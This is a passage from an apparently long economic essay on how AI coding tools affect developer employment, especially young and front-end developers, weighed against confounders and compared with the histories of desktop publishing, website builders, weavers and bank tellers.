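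Coder employment grew by about 4.9% a year before ChatGPT's release and by about 1% a year afterwards. In industries where coders make up more than a tenth of the workforce, their employment stopped growing.

A slump in those industries, rather than AI, could have caused the slowdown. To allow for this, Crane and Soto estimated how many coders there would be if coder employment had changed at the same rate as employment of other workers in each industry. In a hypothetical example, software firms and banks each employ 100 coders. Employment of other staff falls by 10% at the software firms and rises by 4% at the banks, so the method predicts 194 coders (90 + 104). If the actual number is 180, something specific to coders accounts for the difference of 14.

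After this adjustment, coder employment still grew about 3.2 percentage points a year more slowly than before ChatGPT. Over three years, that slowdown adds up to roughly 500,000 coding jobs that would otherwise have existed. Crane and Soto don't conclude that AI destroyed that many jobs. Many of the people who would have held them will have found other work, and some may be managers who now write code with AI.

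The adjustment may also attribute too little of the slowdown in coder employment to the industries' general troubles. In the industries that employ the most coders, growth in coder employment slowed by 6.2 percentage points a year, and the adjustment attributes 2.7 of those points to the industries. Yet employers' payroll reports, which the paper also includes, show that total employment in such industries went from growing by 3.8% a year before the pandemic to shrinking by 1% a year after ChatGPT's release. If the whole 4.8-point change came from general troubles, only about 1.4 points of the slowdown would be specific to coders, compared with 3.6 in the paper. The true figure could be in between, because the payroll totals include coders, so hiring fewer of them would itself slow the industries' growth.

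Crane and Soto ran the same test on the occupations with the least AI use and found no significant change in the full data, which suggests the method doesn't find a slowdown everywhere. When they changed the definition of a coder to make the group about a quarter larger or smaller, nearly all the estimates still pointed to a slowdown, but about half were no longer statistically significant.

ADP Research, part of the largest American payroll company, found that the United States employed fewer software developers in January 2024 than six years earlier. Crane and Soto's coders grew rapidly in number over the same period, but they are a broader group, and ADP's research relies on its clients' payrolls, so both results may be right for the people they cover.

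### Young workers on company payrolls

The main evidence on beginners comes from a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who used ADP's payroll records to track young workers in jobs exposed to AI. The August 2026 version covers between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at firms that used ADP continuously from January 2021 to June 2026. The researchers divided occupations into five groups by exposure. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the two most exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the other three (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

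Successive versions of the study reported falls of 13%, 16% and 19%, but this sequence overstates how fast the effect has grown because the first two figures come from a stricter comparison of jobs within the same firm. Suppose a struggling company cuts its young staff by 10% in less exposed jobs and by 25% in exposed ones. The stricter method attributes the 10% to the company's general trouble and counts only the remaining gap, about 17% (1 − 0.75/0.90). The simpler measure behind the 19% figure makes no such allowance. By that measure, the gap was already 15% in July 2025, so it widened by four percentage points in eleven months. Brynjolfsson and colleagues now emphasise the simpler measure because it requires no modelling choices. The stricter results also changed more when they improved their data processing.

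In October 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab reported that since ChatGPT's release, employment had fallen sharply among software developers aged 22 to 25, fallen modestly in the next-youngest groups and grown among older developers.

Employers caused the gap mainly by hiring fewer young people. After 2022, young workers in exposed jobs became less likely to leave or lose their jobs, by at least as much as those in less exposed jobs. A company can shrink its group of young developers without dismissing anyone, because developers leave the group when they turn 26. If it has 100 developers spread evenly over the ages 22 to 25, about 25 turn 26 each year, so hiring 15 replacements instead of 25 reduces the group by 10%.

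Base salaries changed much less than employment. For a time, pay rose somewhat faster for developers aged 22 to 25 than for older developers, perhaps only because companies were hiring fewer of the lowest-paid beginners.

ADP's clients aren't typical of the whole economy. Among young workers, employment in the most exposed jobs fell behind employment in the least exposed by 13 percentage points between 2022 and 2024 in the ADP data. In a large Census Bureau survey, the gap was only 2 points, which could be due to chance alone. The gaps are much closer in professional, information and financial services, at 23 points in the ADP data and 21 in the survey. Many developers work in those industries, so the ADP results are probably a better guide to developers than to young workers in general.

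### Companies that adopt AI

High exposure to AI doesn't mean that a company uses it, so Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, searched job postings for companies recruiting someone to introduce generative AI into their work. In the May 2026 version of the paper, 10,433 of about 281,000 American firms had posted such a job by March 2025. These adopters were 3.7% of the firms but had about 16% of the jobs recorded in the paper's LinkedIn profile data.

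From 2015 to 2022, junior employment followed parallel trends at adopters and other firms. It then fell at adopters relative to the other firms, by about 9% after six quarters. Senior employment at adopters kept rising on its earlier trend.

A stricter test compares juniors with seniors at the same firm, so a lost contract that hits both groups equally doesn't affect the result. It also allows juniors and seniors to follow different trends in each industry. If all software companies had come to prefer experienced staff, that shift wouldn't be counted as an effect of AI. The fall was again about 9%, and slower hiring again explained most of it.

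Hosseini and Lichtinger also found that tasks AI could do became less common in the adopters' ads for junior jobs, but not in those for senior jobs. This is more direct evidence of task displacement than a change in employment would be, though the paper covers many occupations, not just developers.

The 9% could partly reflect companies' staffing plans rather than the effect of AI, because a company that has already decided to manage with fewer juniors might recruit an AI specialist as part of the same plan. An error in the other direction is also likely. A firm whose developers use AI counts as a non-adopter if it never advertises for a specialist, which makes adopters and non-adopters look more alike than they are.

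Evidence from Denmark is less worrying. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that studies there found effects on employment and pay of less than 1%.

### The hiring boom, interest rates and taxes

All three American studies compare the years before and after late 2022, when several other things changed for software companies. Most obviously, the pandemic hiring boom ended. Employment in the software industry grew by more than 10% a year between February 2020 and October 2022, and developer postings on the job site Indeed fell by more than half over 2022 and 2023. Crane and Soto found that by 2025, employment in coder-heavy industries was about where it would have been if it had kept growing at its pre-pandemic rate, so much of the later slowdown may have been a correction after the boom.

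Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer this objection for exposed jobs as a whole. Among young workers, the most exposed occupations gained about 13 percentage points on the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, then lost that gain by November 2022. A mere correction should have stopped at that point, but the most exposed occupations fell another 17 points relative to the least exposed. This answer is weaker for developers because the software industry was still growing quickly when ChatGPT appeared and its correction had barely begun.

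At about the same time, the Federal Reserve raised interest rates by more than five percentage points between March 2022 and the summer of 2023, which made it expensive to borrow for projects that would take years to earn money. According to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026), Google economists Iscenko and Millet (2026) argue that higher rates explain the fall better than AI does, and that employment in jobs exposed to AI began falling before ChatGPT's release. Google sells AI and has an interest in that conclusion, but the timing makes it hard to attribute the whole fall to AI.

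In the August 2026 version of their study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this and several other explanations by adjusting for differences between occupations. The table shows how much employment of workers aged 22 to 25 changed from November 2022 to June 2026 in the most exposed fifth of occupations, relative to the least exposed fifth.

| Adjustment | Relative change, percentage points |
|---|---|
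| None | −18 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 |
| Remote work | −15 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 |
| All three | −8, not significant |

Adjusting for interest rates makes no difference, but the measure of rate sensitivity may not suit developers. It uses data from before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that make physical goods, so construction counts as highly sensitive. A software start-up that can't raise money when rates are high may be just as sensitive without being counted that way. Hosseini and Lichtinger ran a better test, checking whether junior employment at AI-adopting firms had responded more strongly to past interest-rate surprises, and found no evidence that it had.

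Adjusting for education changes the estimate most. Occupations that employ many graduates are also the most exposed to AI, so the effects of education and AI are hard to separate. If the pandemic damaged students' skills and employers responded by hiring fewer graduates, the adjusted figure of 9 points is closer to AI's effect. If AI replaces the kind of knowledge that universities teach, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect, and 18 points is the better figure.

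A 2022 change in US tax law affected developers in particular. Companies could no longer deduct research costs, including developers' salaries, in the year they paid them, and had to spread the deduction over five years. In a simplified example, a company has $1.2 million in revenue and spends $1 million on developers. Under the old rule, it would have paid tax on a profit of $200,000. If it can deduct only a fifth of the salaries in the first year, its taxable profit is $1 million, and at a rate of 21% it owes $210,000, which is more than its entire profit. Small software companies with little cash would have had a strong reason to postpone hiring.

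The evidence on the tax rule is mixed. Crane and Soto cite one study that found companies spent less on research and another that found no fall in their internal research. Their own estimate is almost as large in industries that employ relatively few coders, where the rule should have mattered less. Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic research in July 2025, but the gap for young workers in exposed jobs continued to widen over the following year, which suggests that the rule wasn't its main cause.

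Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the gap is nearly the same when they leave out all computer occupations, and only slightly smaller when they leave out technology firms. This is good evidence that young workers' problems aren't confined to the technology industry. But it can't show why employment fell among young developers, because the test removes them from the data. The tax rule and the hiring boom could have caused much of that fall even if AI caused the fall in other exposed jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute the drop among young developers to various factors.

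A weak job market could also hurt beginners more than others. The St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026) argues that when companies neither hire nor dismiss many people, those without a job suffer most because they depend on new vacancies. This would explain why young people in general are struggling, but it doesn't explain as easily why those in jobs exposed to AI are doing worse. One reason could be that graduates in these jobs usually start work later and so depend more on current hiring, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree.

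### Was AI good enough in time?

Early coding assistants could complete a few lines of code but couldn't do a junior developer's job. AI systems solved 4.4% of the problems on a software-engineering benchmark in 2023 and 71.7% in 2024. Yet almost half of the fall that Brynjolfsson and colleagues first reported had happened by June 2023, according to Iscenko and Millet. If AI were the main cause, employers would have had to react within months to tools that weren't yet very good.

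Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen partly concede the point in their reply, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026). When they compare jobs within the same firm, the fall in employment of young workers in exposed jobs becomes significant only in 2024, and they write that other factors probably caused at least part of the earlier decline. The estimated within-firm fall still reached about 16% by October 2025. A start in 2024 fits the improvement in AI much better than an earlier start, and it also fits Crane and Soto's data, in which the gap between actual and predicted coder employment widened substantially only from the middle of that year. However, Crane and Soto's formal test for a change in trend finds one in June 2022, which they suspect reflects a mixture of the pandemic's end and a later effect of AI.

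Hosseini and Lichtinger, whose data show the fall beginning in early 2023, suggest that companies acted in anticipation of what AI would be able to do. A company that expects AI to do a beginner's work in two years may decide not to spend those two years training a beginner. Delaying hiring costs less than dismissing people and is easier to reverse, so hiring would fall first. This explanation is plausible, but they can't test it with their data. If it is right and companies expected too much from AI, some of the fall would be temporary.

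### The recovery in developer postings

Developer postings have since started to recover. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a July 2026 policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, reports that they grew faster than postings for other occupations over the previous year. Indeed's count of US developer postings rose 14% in the year to April 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

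The brief concludes that AI has probably had little effect on total employment so far. Since 2022, the unemployment rate has risen by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of jobs and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. The brief also cites a study in which companies that bought AI services increased their employment by 10% over two years. That study covers all staff, so its result is consistent with a fall in junior jobs. Companies that are already growing may also be more likely to buy AI.

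The recovery started from a low level. In late February 2026, developer postings were still 29% below their February 2020 level, according to FRED's *Software Development Job Postings on Indeed in the United States*.

Beginners have gained less from the recovery in developer postings than the total suggests. Indeed Hiring Lab found that senior roles accounted for 71% of the net increase between May 2025 and May 2026, and jobs with AI in the title accounted for 37%, with some jobs in both groups. More than 47% of developer postings mentioned AI in April 2026. If that share was below about 40% a year earlier, the number of postings that don't mention AI fell during the recovery. The rise in postings is therefore compatible with the payroll records, which show employment growing for older developers and falling for the youngest.

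The recovery gives some support to economists who expect cheaper software to create more work. TPRI (2026), a report from Boston University, argues that this has happened in software for decades. Each improvement in productivity lowered prices and led to new products, and demand was elastic enough for the number of developers to rise. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) also rejects the idea that developers will lose their jobs once AI passes some level of ability. But postings can also recover because interest rates fall or a hiring slump ends, so the recovery alone doesn't show how elastic demand is now.

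### From developers to front-end developers

If front-end developers resemble other developers, the most likely effect so far is fewer openings for beginners, while experienced people keep their jobs. TalentNeuron's figures and Faye's postponed internship both fit this pattern. The risk to beginners may be greater in front-end work than elsewhere, because AI tools can now turn a design into a plausible page, and simple pages are a natural first assignment. None of the three studies tested whether front-end beginners are at greater risk.

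The continued growth in coding jobs doesn't rule out a collapse in front-end employment, because front-end work is such a small part of these datasets. The 87,400 web developers in the official count for 2025 equal about 1.5% of Crane and Soto's 5.8 million coders. If a quarter of them lost their jobs, total coder employment would fall by less than 0.4%. Even at the slower growth rate of 1% a year, the total would recover within five months.

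If employers merged front-end and back-end roles, the change would be just as hard to detect, because a front-end specialist who becomes a full-stack developer still counts as an employed developer in the ADP data and the household survey. To tell this change from job loss, researchers would have to follow individual front-end developers from job to job, which they could do with LinkedIn profiles.

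The payroll records also miss many web developers. The ADP sample includes few firms with under ten employees and excludes the self-employed, who make up nearly a fifth of web developers. Small agencies and freelancers often build simple sites for small businesses, which is the work AI tools do best, so they could be losing more work than developers at big companies. But some may be gaining, if AI lets one person take on projects that used to need a team.

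Demand remains strong for some specialists. OpenAI was offering front-end developers between $255,000 and $450,000 in 2025, according to LeadDev, and the start-up Henry AI was looking for front-end developers who could also design interfaces and talk to clients. A beginner who can only turn finished designs into code wouldn't qualify for either job.

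## Desktop publishing and website builders

A front-end developer who turns finished designs into code is in much the same position as a typesetter in the early 1980s. Graphic designers decided how a printed page should look, and typesetters turned the design into something a printer could use. Page-layout software then let designers do the typesetting themselves, and typesetting nearly disappeared as an occupation while graphic design grew. Website builders, which spread from the late 1990s, also let people make websites without a specialist, but web development has remained a well-paid occupation.

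### How a page reached the press

In 1980, a magazine designer drew each page layout on paper and marked the typeface and size of each piece of text. A typesetter keyed the text into a phototypesetting machine, which projected the letters onto photographic paper. A compositor cut the paper into columns and pasted them onto a board. The printer's staff photographed the board and made a printing plate from the film. If an editor cut two lines from an article, the designer marked the change and sent the page back, and the typesetter and compositor had to redo their work.

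Apple's Macintosh, the laser printer and programs such as Aldus PageMaker changed this sequence. CreativePro's *More Print Than Not* (2006) dates their combination to between 1984 and 1986. The economist James Bessen explains in *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (2016) that designers began to set the type themselves because they could make each revision on the screen instead of sending the page back and waiting.

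| Task | Before desktop publishing | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding on the layout | Designer | Designer |
| Setting the text in type | Typesetter | Designer, editor or office worker |
| Pasting up the page | Compositor | Designer, editor or office worker |
| Making corrections | Typesetter and compositor, following the designer's marks | Whoever has the file |
| Making the printing plate | Camera operator and platemaker | Prepress technician, increasingly straight from the file |

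According to the trade magazine Printing Impressions, clients used to pay heavily for paste-up, camera work and repeated proofs before printing could begin. Printing firms lost much of that revenue once designers prepared the pages.

Typesetters were losing control of their trade before desktop publishing arrived. In 1964, the New York branch of their union, the International Typographical Union, signed a contract that let newspapers set type from punched tape (*American Graphic Design in the 1990s*, 2019). In a 1980 documentary about the last night of hot-metal typesetting at *The New York Times*, a compositor with 26 years in the trade says that his knowledge is "locked up in a little box now called a computer". *As the Ink Fades* (Neuschatz and Brown, 2017) discusses how the union lost its power because it couldn't adapt to such changes. The union dissolved in 1986, too early for desktop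 publishing to have been the main cause.

### The numbers from 1987 to 2025

In WhatTheyThink's *Desktop Publishing's Legacy*, the industry analyst Joe Webb compared employment in 1987 with employment about 20 years later. Prepress trade shops set type, separated colours and made plates for other companies.

| | 1987 | Around 2008 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees of prepress trade shops | 70,000 | 25,000 | −64% |
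| Employees of graphic design firms | 52,000 | 73,000 | +40% |
| Freelance graphic designers | about 4,000 | 90,000 | more than twentyfold |

The number of American typesetting firms peaked at more than 4,000 around 1990, according to WhatTheyThink, several years after the first page-layout programs appeared. Someone studying these firms in 1988 might have concluded that the software had no effect on them.

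The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 89,370 prepress technicians, a category that includes typesetters, in *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002* and 72,050 in *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2005*, a fall of 19% in about three years. By then, most of the typesetters in that category had gone. In its *Prepress Technicians and Workers* profile, which uses 2006 figures, the Bureau attributes the loss of most typesetting and composition jobs to desktop publishing software.

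For later years, FRED's *Employed full time* gives estimates from a household survey. The survey includes few prepress workers, so the estimates vary widely from year to year. For example, they fell from 15,000 in 2024 to 6,000 in 2025. Three-year averages are more reliable, and they fell by about 80%, from about 53,000 full-time employees in 2000–02 to about 10,000 in 2023–25.

The software also created the occupation of desktop publisher, someone who arranged other people's text and pictures into finished pages on a computer. The table combines Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for 2002, 2011 (from *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2011*) and 2020 (from a later release) with figures from Adobe for 2025.

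| Year | Employed desktop publishers | Median pay | Median pay in 2025 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 34,280 | $31,620 | about $57,000 |
| 2011 | 18,620 | $36,800 | about $53,000 |
| 2020 | 7,090 | $47,560 | about $59,000 |
| 2025 | 3,350 | $55,290 | $55,290 |

Nine out of ten of these jobs disappeared in 23 years, but median pay, adjusted for inflation, ended close to where it started. Steady pay is therefore poor evidence that an occupation is safe. Median pay includes only people who still have the job, and employers have to pay them enough to keep them from leaving for other work.

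Desktop publishing was easy to learn, so it didn't remain a separate job. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Desktop Publishers* attributes the continuing decline to graphic designers, web designers and editors increasingly doing the work themselves, and to organisations printing less. It counts 4,600 jobs in 2025, including the self-employed, and projects 4,000 in 2035.

There were 32,000 desktop publishers in 2006, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected little or no change in that number by 2016, although it had already noticed that people in other occupations were learning to do the work. Two years later, when the number had fallen to 26,400, the bureau projected a rapid decline for much the same reason.

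Graphic designers far outnumbered desktop publishers throughout. Even after the recent fall in the number of designers, employers had 59 for every desktop publisher in May 2025.

### Substitution and demand

Typesetters lost their jobs because people in another occupation used software to take over the work, not because the software could do everything typesetters did. In a 2016 article, Bessen describes such cases as ones where computers "helped some workers take work from others". Bessen also found that, of the 271 occupations in the 1950 census, only one, elevator operator, had disappeared by 2010 mainly because of automation.

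The elasticity model can include this if it has two occupations instead of one. Suppose designers' output per hour rises by 1%, wages stay the same and buyers get the whole saving. Let e again be the elasticity of demand, here for finished pages, and let S be designers' share of the total wage bill. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily publishers replace typesetters with designers when designers become relatively cheaper. Employment then changes by these percentages:

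Designers: σ − 1 + S(e − σ)

Typesetters: S(e − σ)

Bessen's working paper also divides the terms containing S by e. The formula here omits that division so that it matches the earlier one-occupation formula, e − 1, when designers do all the work (S = 1). In this example, σ is 3, and S is 0.5 because the two occupations start out equal in size and pay.

| Elasticity of demand (e) | Designers | Typesetters | Both together |
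|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | +0.9% | −1.1% | −0.1% |
| 1.5 | +1.25% | −0.75% | +0.25% |
| 3 | +2% | none | +1% |

Total employment still depends on whether e is above 1, but substitution determines who gets the work. Typesetters lose jobs whenever e is below σ, even if cheaper pages increase orders enough to raise total employment. With page-layout software, a designer could do nearly everything a typesetter did, so σ was probably so high that no realistic growth in demand would have saved typesetters' jobs.

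It is harder to tell whether e was above 1. In Webb's figures, prepress shops, design firms and freelancers together grew from 126,000 workers to 188,000. That 49% increase looks like strong demand, since American employment grew by only about 30% over the same period. But without the freelancers, the total fell by 20%, from 122,000 to 98,000. The 1987 figure of 4,000 freelancers is doubtful, because graphic design had no industry code then and many people who did it called themselves illustrators. By 2008, many designers were also making websites, and some of that work would have existed even if printed pages had stayed expensive.

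Webb's table also leaves out typesetters at newspapers and printing plants, and designers employed by companies outside the design industry. These omissions make the size of the net gain unclear, although the direction of each change is clear.

Bessen tested the wider pattern with data on 317 American occupations from 1980 to 2013. At the average level of computer use, employment in an occupation grew about 1.7 percentage points a year faster than it would have without computers. But occupations grew more slowly when other workers in the same industry used computers more. On net, computer use raised employment by about 0.45% a year across all occupations but lowered it by 0.43% a year in the lowest-paid quarter.

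Employers may have had more reason to buy computers for occupations that were already growing, so these results might not show that computers caused the growth. Bessen checked this by using the time that workers spend sitting down to predict computer use, which assumes that sitting is related to job growth only through computer use. That assumption is questionable, because office work was expanding for many reasons. The data also exclude the self-employed, who were a large part of the growth in graphic design.

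### What became of the typesetters

There is no good count of how many typesetters became designers. Bessen, who developed an early desktop publishing program in the 1980s, recalls in Boston University School of Law's *Automation Doesn’t Mean Automatic Unemployment* (2020) that many typesetters learned computer skills and became desktop publishers. That is a smaller step than becoming a designer. The Bureau of Labor Statistics listed "typographers" and "compositors" among the job titles that desktop publishers held, so some people may have changed category without changing employer.

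Desktop publishing can't have absorbed most former prepress workers. It had 34,280 jobs in 2002, fewer than half the number of prepress workers in trade shops alone in 1987. Nearly half of those desktop publishing jobs had gone by 2011, when a typesetter who retrained at 35 in 1990 would have been 56. Graphic design offered more jobs but was harder to enter. Employers now typically expect graphic designers to have a bachelor's degree and desktop publishers to have an associate's degree.

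The pay figures cover typesetters' trades before and after desktop publishing, but they don't track the same individuals. Union wage rates in the printing trades rose by 20.1% in the two years to September 1980, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Printing Trades, September 2, 1980* (1982). Consumer prices rose by about 26%, so printers were losing purchasing power before desktop publishing existed.

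In 2002, desktop publishers earned a median of $15.20 an hour and prepress technicians $14.98, so a typesetter who became a desktop publisher probably earned about as much as one who stayed in prepress. Those who left for other factory work may have taken a pay cut, because in 2006 prepress workers earned about 22% more than production workers in general. The median pay for prepress technicians rose by 5% between 2002 and 2005, while prices rose by about 8%, so their pay fell in real terms.

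A Dutch study by Bessen and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much individual workers lose when their employers automate. It covers about five million workers at nearly 36,500 companies from 2000 to 2016. Over five years, workers at companies that invested in automation lost an average of 11% of one year's earnings, and Dutch benefits replaced only 13% of the loss. For someone earning $40,000 a year, that would be $4,400, of which benefits would cover about $570. The average includes people who kept their jobs, so typesetters who had to leave a disappearing trade may well have lost more.

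Bessen's 2016 article concludes that the jobs computers transfer from one occupation to another tend to be low-paid and low-skilled. Typesetters are an exception. The compositor at *The New York Times* had served a six-year apprenticeship, and their union was once among the strongest in the United States, but neither the training nor the union protected the trade once people outside it could do the work.

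### Websites without code

The first people to build commercial websites typed the HTML by hand. In the late 1990s, visual editors such as Microsoft FrontPage and Macromedia Dreamweaver let users arrange a page on the screen while the program wrote the code. WordPress, released in 2003, is free software that keeps a site's text separate from its theme, a ready-made design that controls how every page looks. Users can add a shop or a booking form by installing a plug-in. Squarespace and Wix, which appeared over the next few years, sell templates, a visual editor and hosting together for a monthly fee.

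Like page-layout software, website builders shortened the time between deciding on a change and seeing it made. A restaurant that wanted to update its opening hours used to email its web developer and wait. With WordPress, the manager can log in and type the new hours.

Official statistics can't show how these tools affected web developers at first, because the government's occupational classification had no separate category for them until its 2010 revision. Their pay in 2015 suggests that the tools hadn't turned web development into low-paid work. Median pay was $64,970 for web developers, compared with $46,900 for graphic designers and $39,840 for desktop publishers, according to Adobe's compilation. Web developers' pay has since stayed slightly ahead of inflation.

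Employment in web development hasn't collapsed either, unlike employment in desktop publishing. The combined number of web developers and interface designers was still growing strongly after 2019, when WordPress was already 16 years old. That growth doesn't show how many web developers there would have been without website builders.

One reason for the difference is that websites became more complicated even as simple ones became easier to build. Online shops needed payment systems, phones required layouts that adapt to small screens, and companies moved whole applications into the browser. Template sites supported little of this at first. Printed pages didn't become more complicated in the same way, so typesetters had no harder kind of typesetting to move into.

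Designers who moved from print to the web had to keep learning new tools. In a 2014 article that InvestMacro republished as *Employers Aren't Just Whining*, Bessen describes how they learned Flash, a program for animated and interactive pages, and a few years later had to learn HTML5, which replaced it. New specialties such as user-interaction design appeared, while art schools still mostly taught print. The economist Arnold Kling quotes Bessen's observation that pay rose strongly for the top tenth of designers but not for the average one. This could be because only some designers managed to learn the new tools, or because employers competed harder for designers who were already the best.

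### The cheap end of the market

Website builders probably did the most damage to people who made simple sites for small businesses. Suppose a freelancer charges $2,000 for a five-page site. A website builder costs $240 a year, and a business owner needs 30 hours to make the site with it. If the owner values that time at $25 an hour, doing it alone costs $990 in the first year. A freelancer who uses the same builder can therefore charge at most $750 on top of the subscription. If the job takes ten hours, the freelancer still earns $75 an hour but needs nearly three such clients to match the income from one $2,000 site.

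The owner also spends more hours than the freelancer, 30 rather than ten. Bessen distinguishes this kind of self-service from automation, using the example of airline ticket kiosks, which moved work from ticket agents to passengers. Such a change can increase the total time a task takes, so paid work can shrink even when the technology saves no labour.

Self-service changes the result of the elasticity model. Suppose professionals build 100 sites a year at 40 hours each. The tools cut the time to 20 hours, the price falls by half, and the elasticity of demand is 1.5. The number of sites rises to 283, which would take professionals about 5,660 hours, up from 4,000. If owners build 40% of the new total themselves, professionals build 170 sites in about 3,400 hours, 15% fewer hours than before. Professionals lose work once owners build more than 29% of all sites. At an elasticity of 2, the threshold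 is 50%, and at an elasticity of 1, they lose work as soon as owners build any sites.

The limit matters less if the owners would never have hired anyone. A hobbyist with a free WordPress blog adds to the number of websites without taking work from a developer.

A similar shift to self-service had happened earlier in printing. By 2006, office workers were laying out newsletters and reports that their companies would once have sent to a printing firm, and newspaper writers and editors were laying out pages. The work was spread among many people and was a small part of each person's job, which is partly why so few of them counted as desktop publishers.

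### What the older software left to people

Page-layout programs such as PageMaker gave users a blank page and didn't write headlines, draw pictures or suggest a composition. They made designers more valuable because designers already knew what to put on the page. Multimodal models can fill the page, so they compete for part of the work that desktop publishing left to designers.

A Squarespace template contains a designer's decisions about type, spacing and colour. Thousands of customers can reuse them, so one designer's work can replace many small commissions. But a template isn't tailored to what each business sells, and a customer who wants something it doesn't allow has to compromise or hire someone. An image-capable AI model can produce a new layout for each customer and revise it on request.

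Even in the 1980s, judgement only partly protected typesetters' jobs. Designers relied on typesetters to space letters and break lines so that a column looked even. Desktop publishing software took over some of those decisions, designers learned to make others, and people making office newsletters often didn't mind poor spacing. A designer's judgement protects the job only if buyers can see the difference it makes and will pay for it.

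Designers benefited from desktop publishing largely because they could set type themselves instead of giving instructions to a typesetter. Clients today work with designers much as designers once worked with typesetters, describing what they need, marking changes and waiting for a new version. If a client can revise a logo by talking to a model, the client may no longer need the designer. The parallel is weaker when clients don't know what they want, since helping them find out is part of a designer's job in a way it never was for a typesetter.

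Price also kept many clients from doing the work themselves. Webb described a $10,000 Macintosh workstation as a powerful tool for a freelancer, but a café that needed one menu a year had no reason to spend that much. The café can now try an image generator for almost nothing.

Bessen's estimates come from a period when software automated parts of occupations and people did the rest, so they can't be used to predict what happens if AI automates whole jobs. He wrote in 2016 that this might eventually happen, though he didn't expect it in more than a few occupations soon.

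Once customers began laying out their own pages, printers employed "preflight" technicians to find missing parts in the files and fix the format before printing. Front-end developers who repair AI-generated pages do similar work. Preflight checks gave some prepress workers new tasks, but they required far less work than typesetting had, and the occupation kept shrinking.

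## Bank tellers, weavers and telephone operators

Typesetting nearly disappeared within a few decades after software took over its main task, but other trades followed different courses. The number of American factory weavers grew during the 19th century even though power looms did almost all the weaving, and it fell only later. Bank tellers kept their jobs as cash machines spread but have been losing them since customers began to bank on their phones. When a city switched to dial telephones, most of the jobs held by its young telephone operators disappeared at once.

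### Weavers and the limits of demand

*Toil and Technology* (Bessen, 2015) reports that factories employed more weavers even as power looms took over 98% of the work that went into each yard of cloth. *AI and Jobs: The Role of Demand* (Bessen, 2018) reports that output per hour in American cotton textiles as a whole rose nearly 30-fold during the 19th century, while consumption of cotton cloth rose 100-fold. If imports and working hours had stayed the same, the industry would have needed more than three times as many workers.

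Employment later collapsed, from over 300,000 production workers in American cotton and synthetic cloth mills in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011. Imports accounted for some of those losses, especially after the mid-1990s, but Bessen also estimates that the elasticity of demand for cotton cloth fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995. It also fell for steel (from 3.49 to 0.16) and cars (from 6.77 to 0.15).

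Bessen's explanation is that people value some uses of cloth more than others. When cloth is expensive, a family buys one set of clothes per person. As the price falls, they buy second shirts, then curtains. Eventually they have cloth for every use they care about, and further price cuts hardly increase sales. If F(p) is the share of all possible purchases that buyers value at less than p, they buy the remaining share, 1 − F(p). The elasticity of demand is p × f(p) / (1 − F(p)), where f(p) measures how many purchases buyers value at almost exactly p.

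In an invented example, buyers would take 1,000 yards of cloth if it were free, and 1,000 × exp(−p) yards at a price of p dollars a yard. Labour is the only cost, at $1 an hour. The elasticity of demand on this curve equals the price in dollars.

| Price per yard | Elasticity of demand | Yards sold | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4.00 | 4 | 18 | 73 |
| $2.00 | 2 | 135 | 271 |
| $1.00 | 1 | 368 | 368 |
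| $0.50 | 0.5 | 607 | 303 |
| $0.25 | 0.25 | 779 | 195 |

The labour needed to make a yard of cloth halves with each row. Total work rises until the price reaches $1, then falls. Bessen's estimates use a different curve, which closely fits two centuries of data. That fit only modestly supports the explanation, because many curves would fit when prices and sales each moved steadily in one direction for so long.

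The size of a technical advance matters too. Starting from $2, a machine that halves the labour raises total hours from 271 to 368, but one that removes seven-eighths of it cuts them to 195. Anyone who applies today's elasticity to a large fall in the cost of design could therefore be wrong about whether employment will rise or fall. In a column for VoxEU, Bessen expects employment to rise in industries with substantial unmet demand. Small businesses that could never afford a designer have such demand, although they may now make their own designs.

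Factory wages stagnated for decades. Weavers' pay rose sharply relative to other workers' only in the late 19th century, as skills such as minding several looms became more valuable. *More Machines, Better Machines…or Better Workers?* (Bessen, 2012) finds that much of the growth in output per hour came from better workers, who spent less time monitoring each loom.

The employment figures also exclude handloom weavers. In Britain, cheap machine-spun yarn first raised demand for these weavers, and then power looms replaced them.

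### Bank tellers, cash machines and phones

American banks began installing cash machines in the 1970s and added them rapidly from the mid-1990s. Between 1988 and 2004, the number of tellers needed to run a branch in the average urban market fell from 20 to 13, according to Bessen's 2015 article. This made branches cheaper to run, so banks competing for customers opened more, and the number of urban branches rose by 43%. Tellers also handled less cash and spent more time selling financial services, particularly to small businesses.

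These figures imply that cities lost 7% of their teller jobs, because the number of branches rose 43% while the number of tellers in each fell 35% (1.43 × 13/20 = 0.93). Bessen's national count, which didn't fall, also includes tellers outside cities.

The essayist David Oks (2026) notes in *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did* that deregulation also encouraged banks to open branches, so cash machines may not explain all of the new ones. If deregulation was the only reason for the new branches, the country had about a third fewer urban tellers than it would have had without cash machines.

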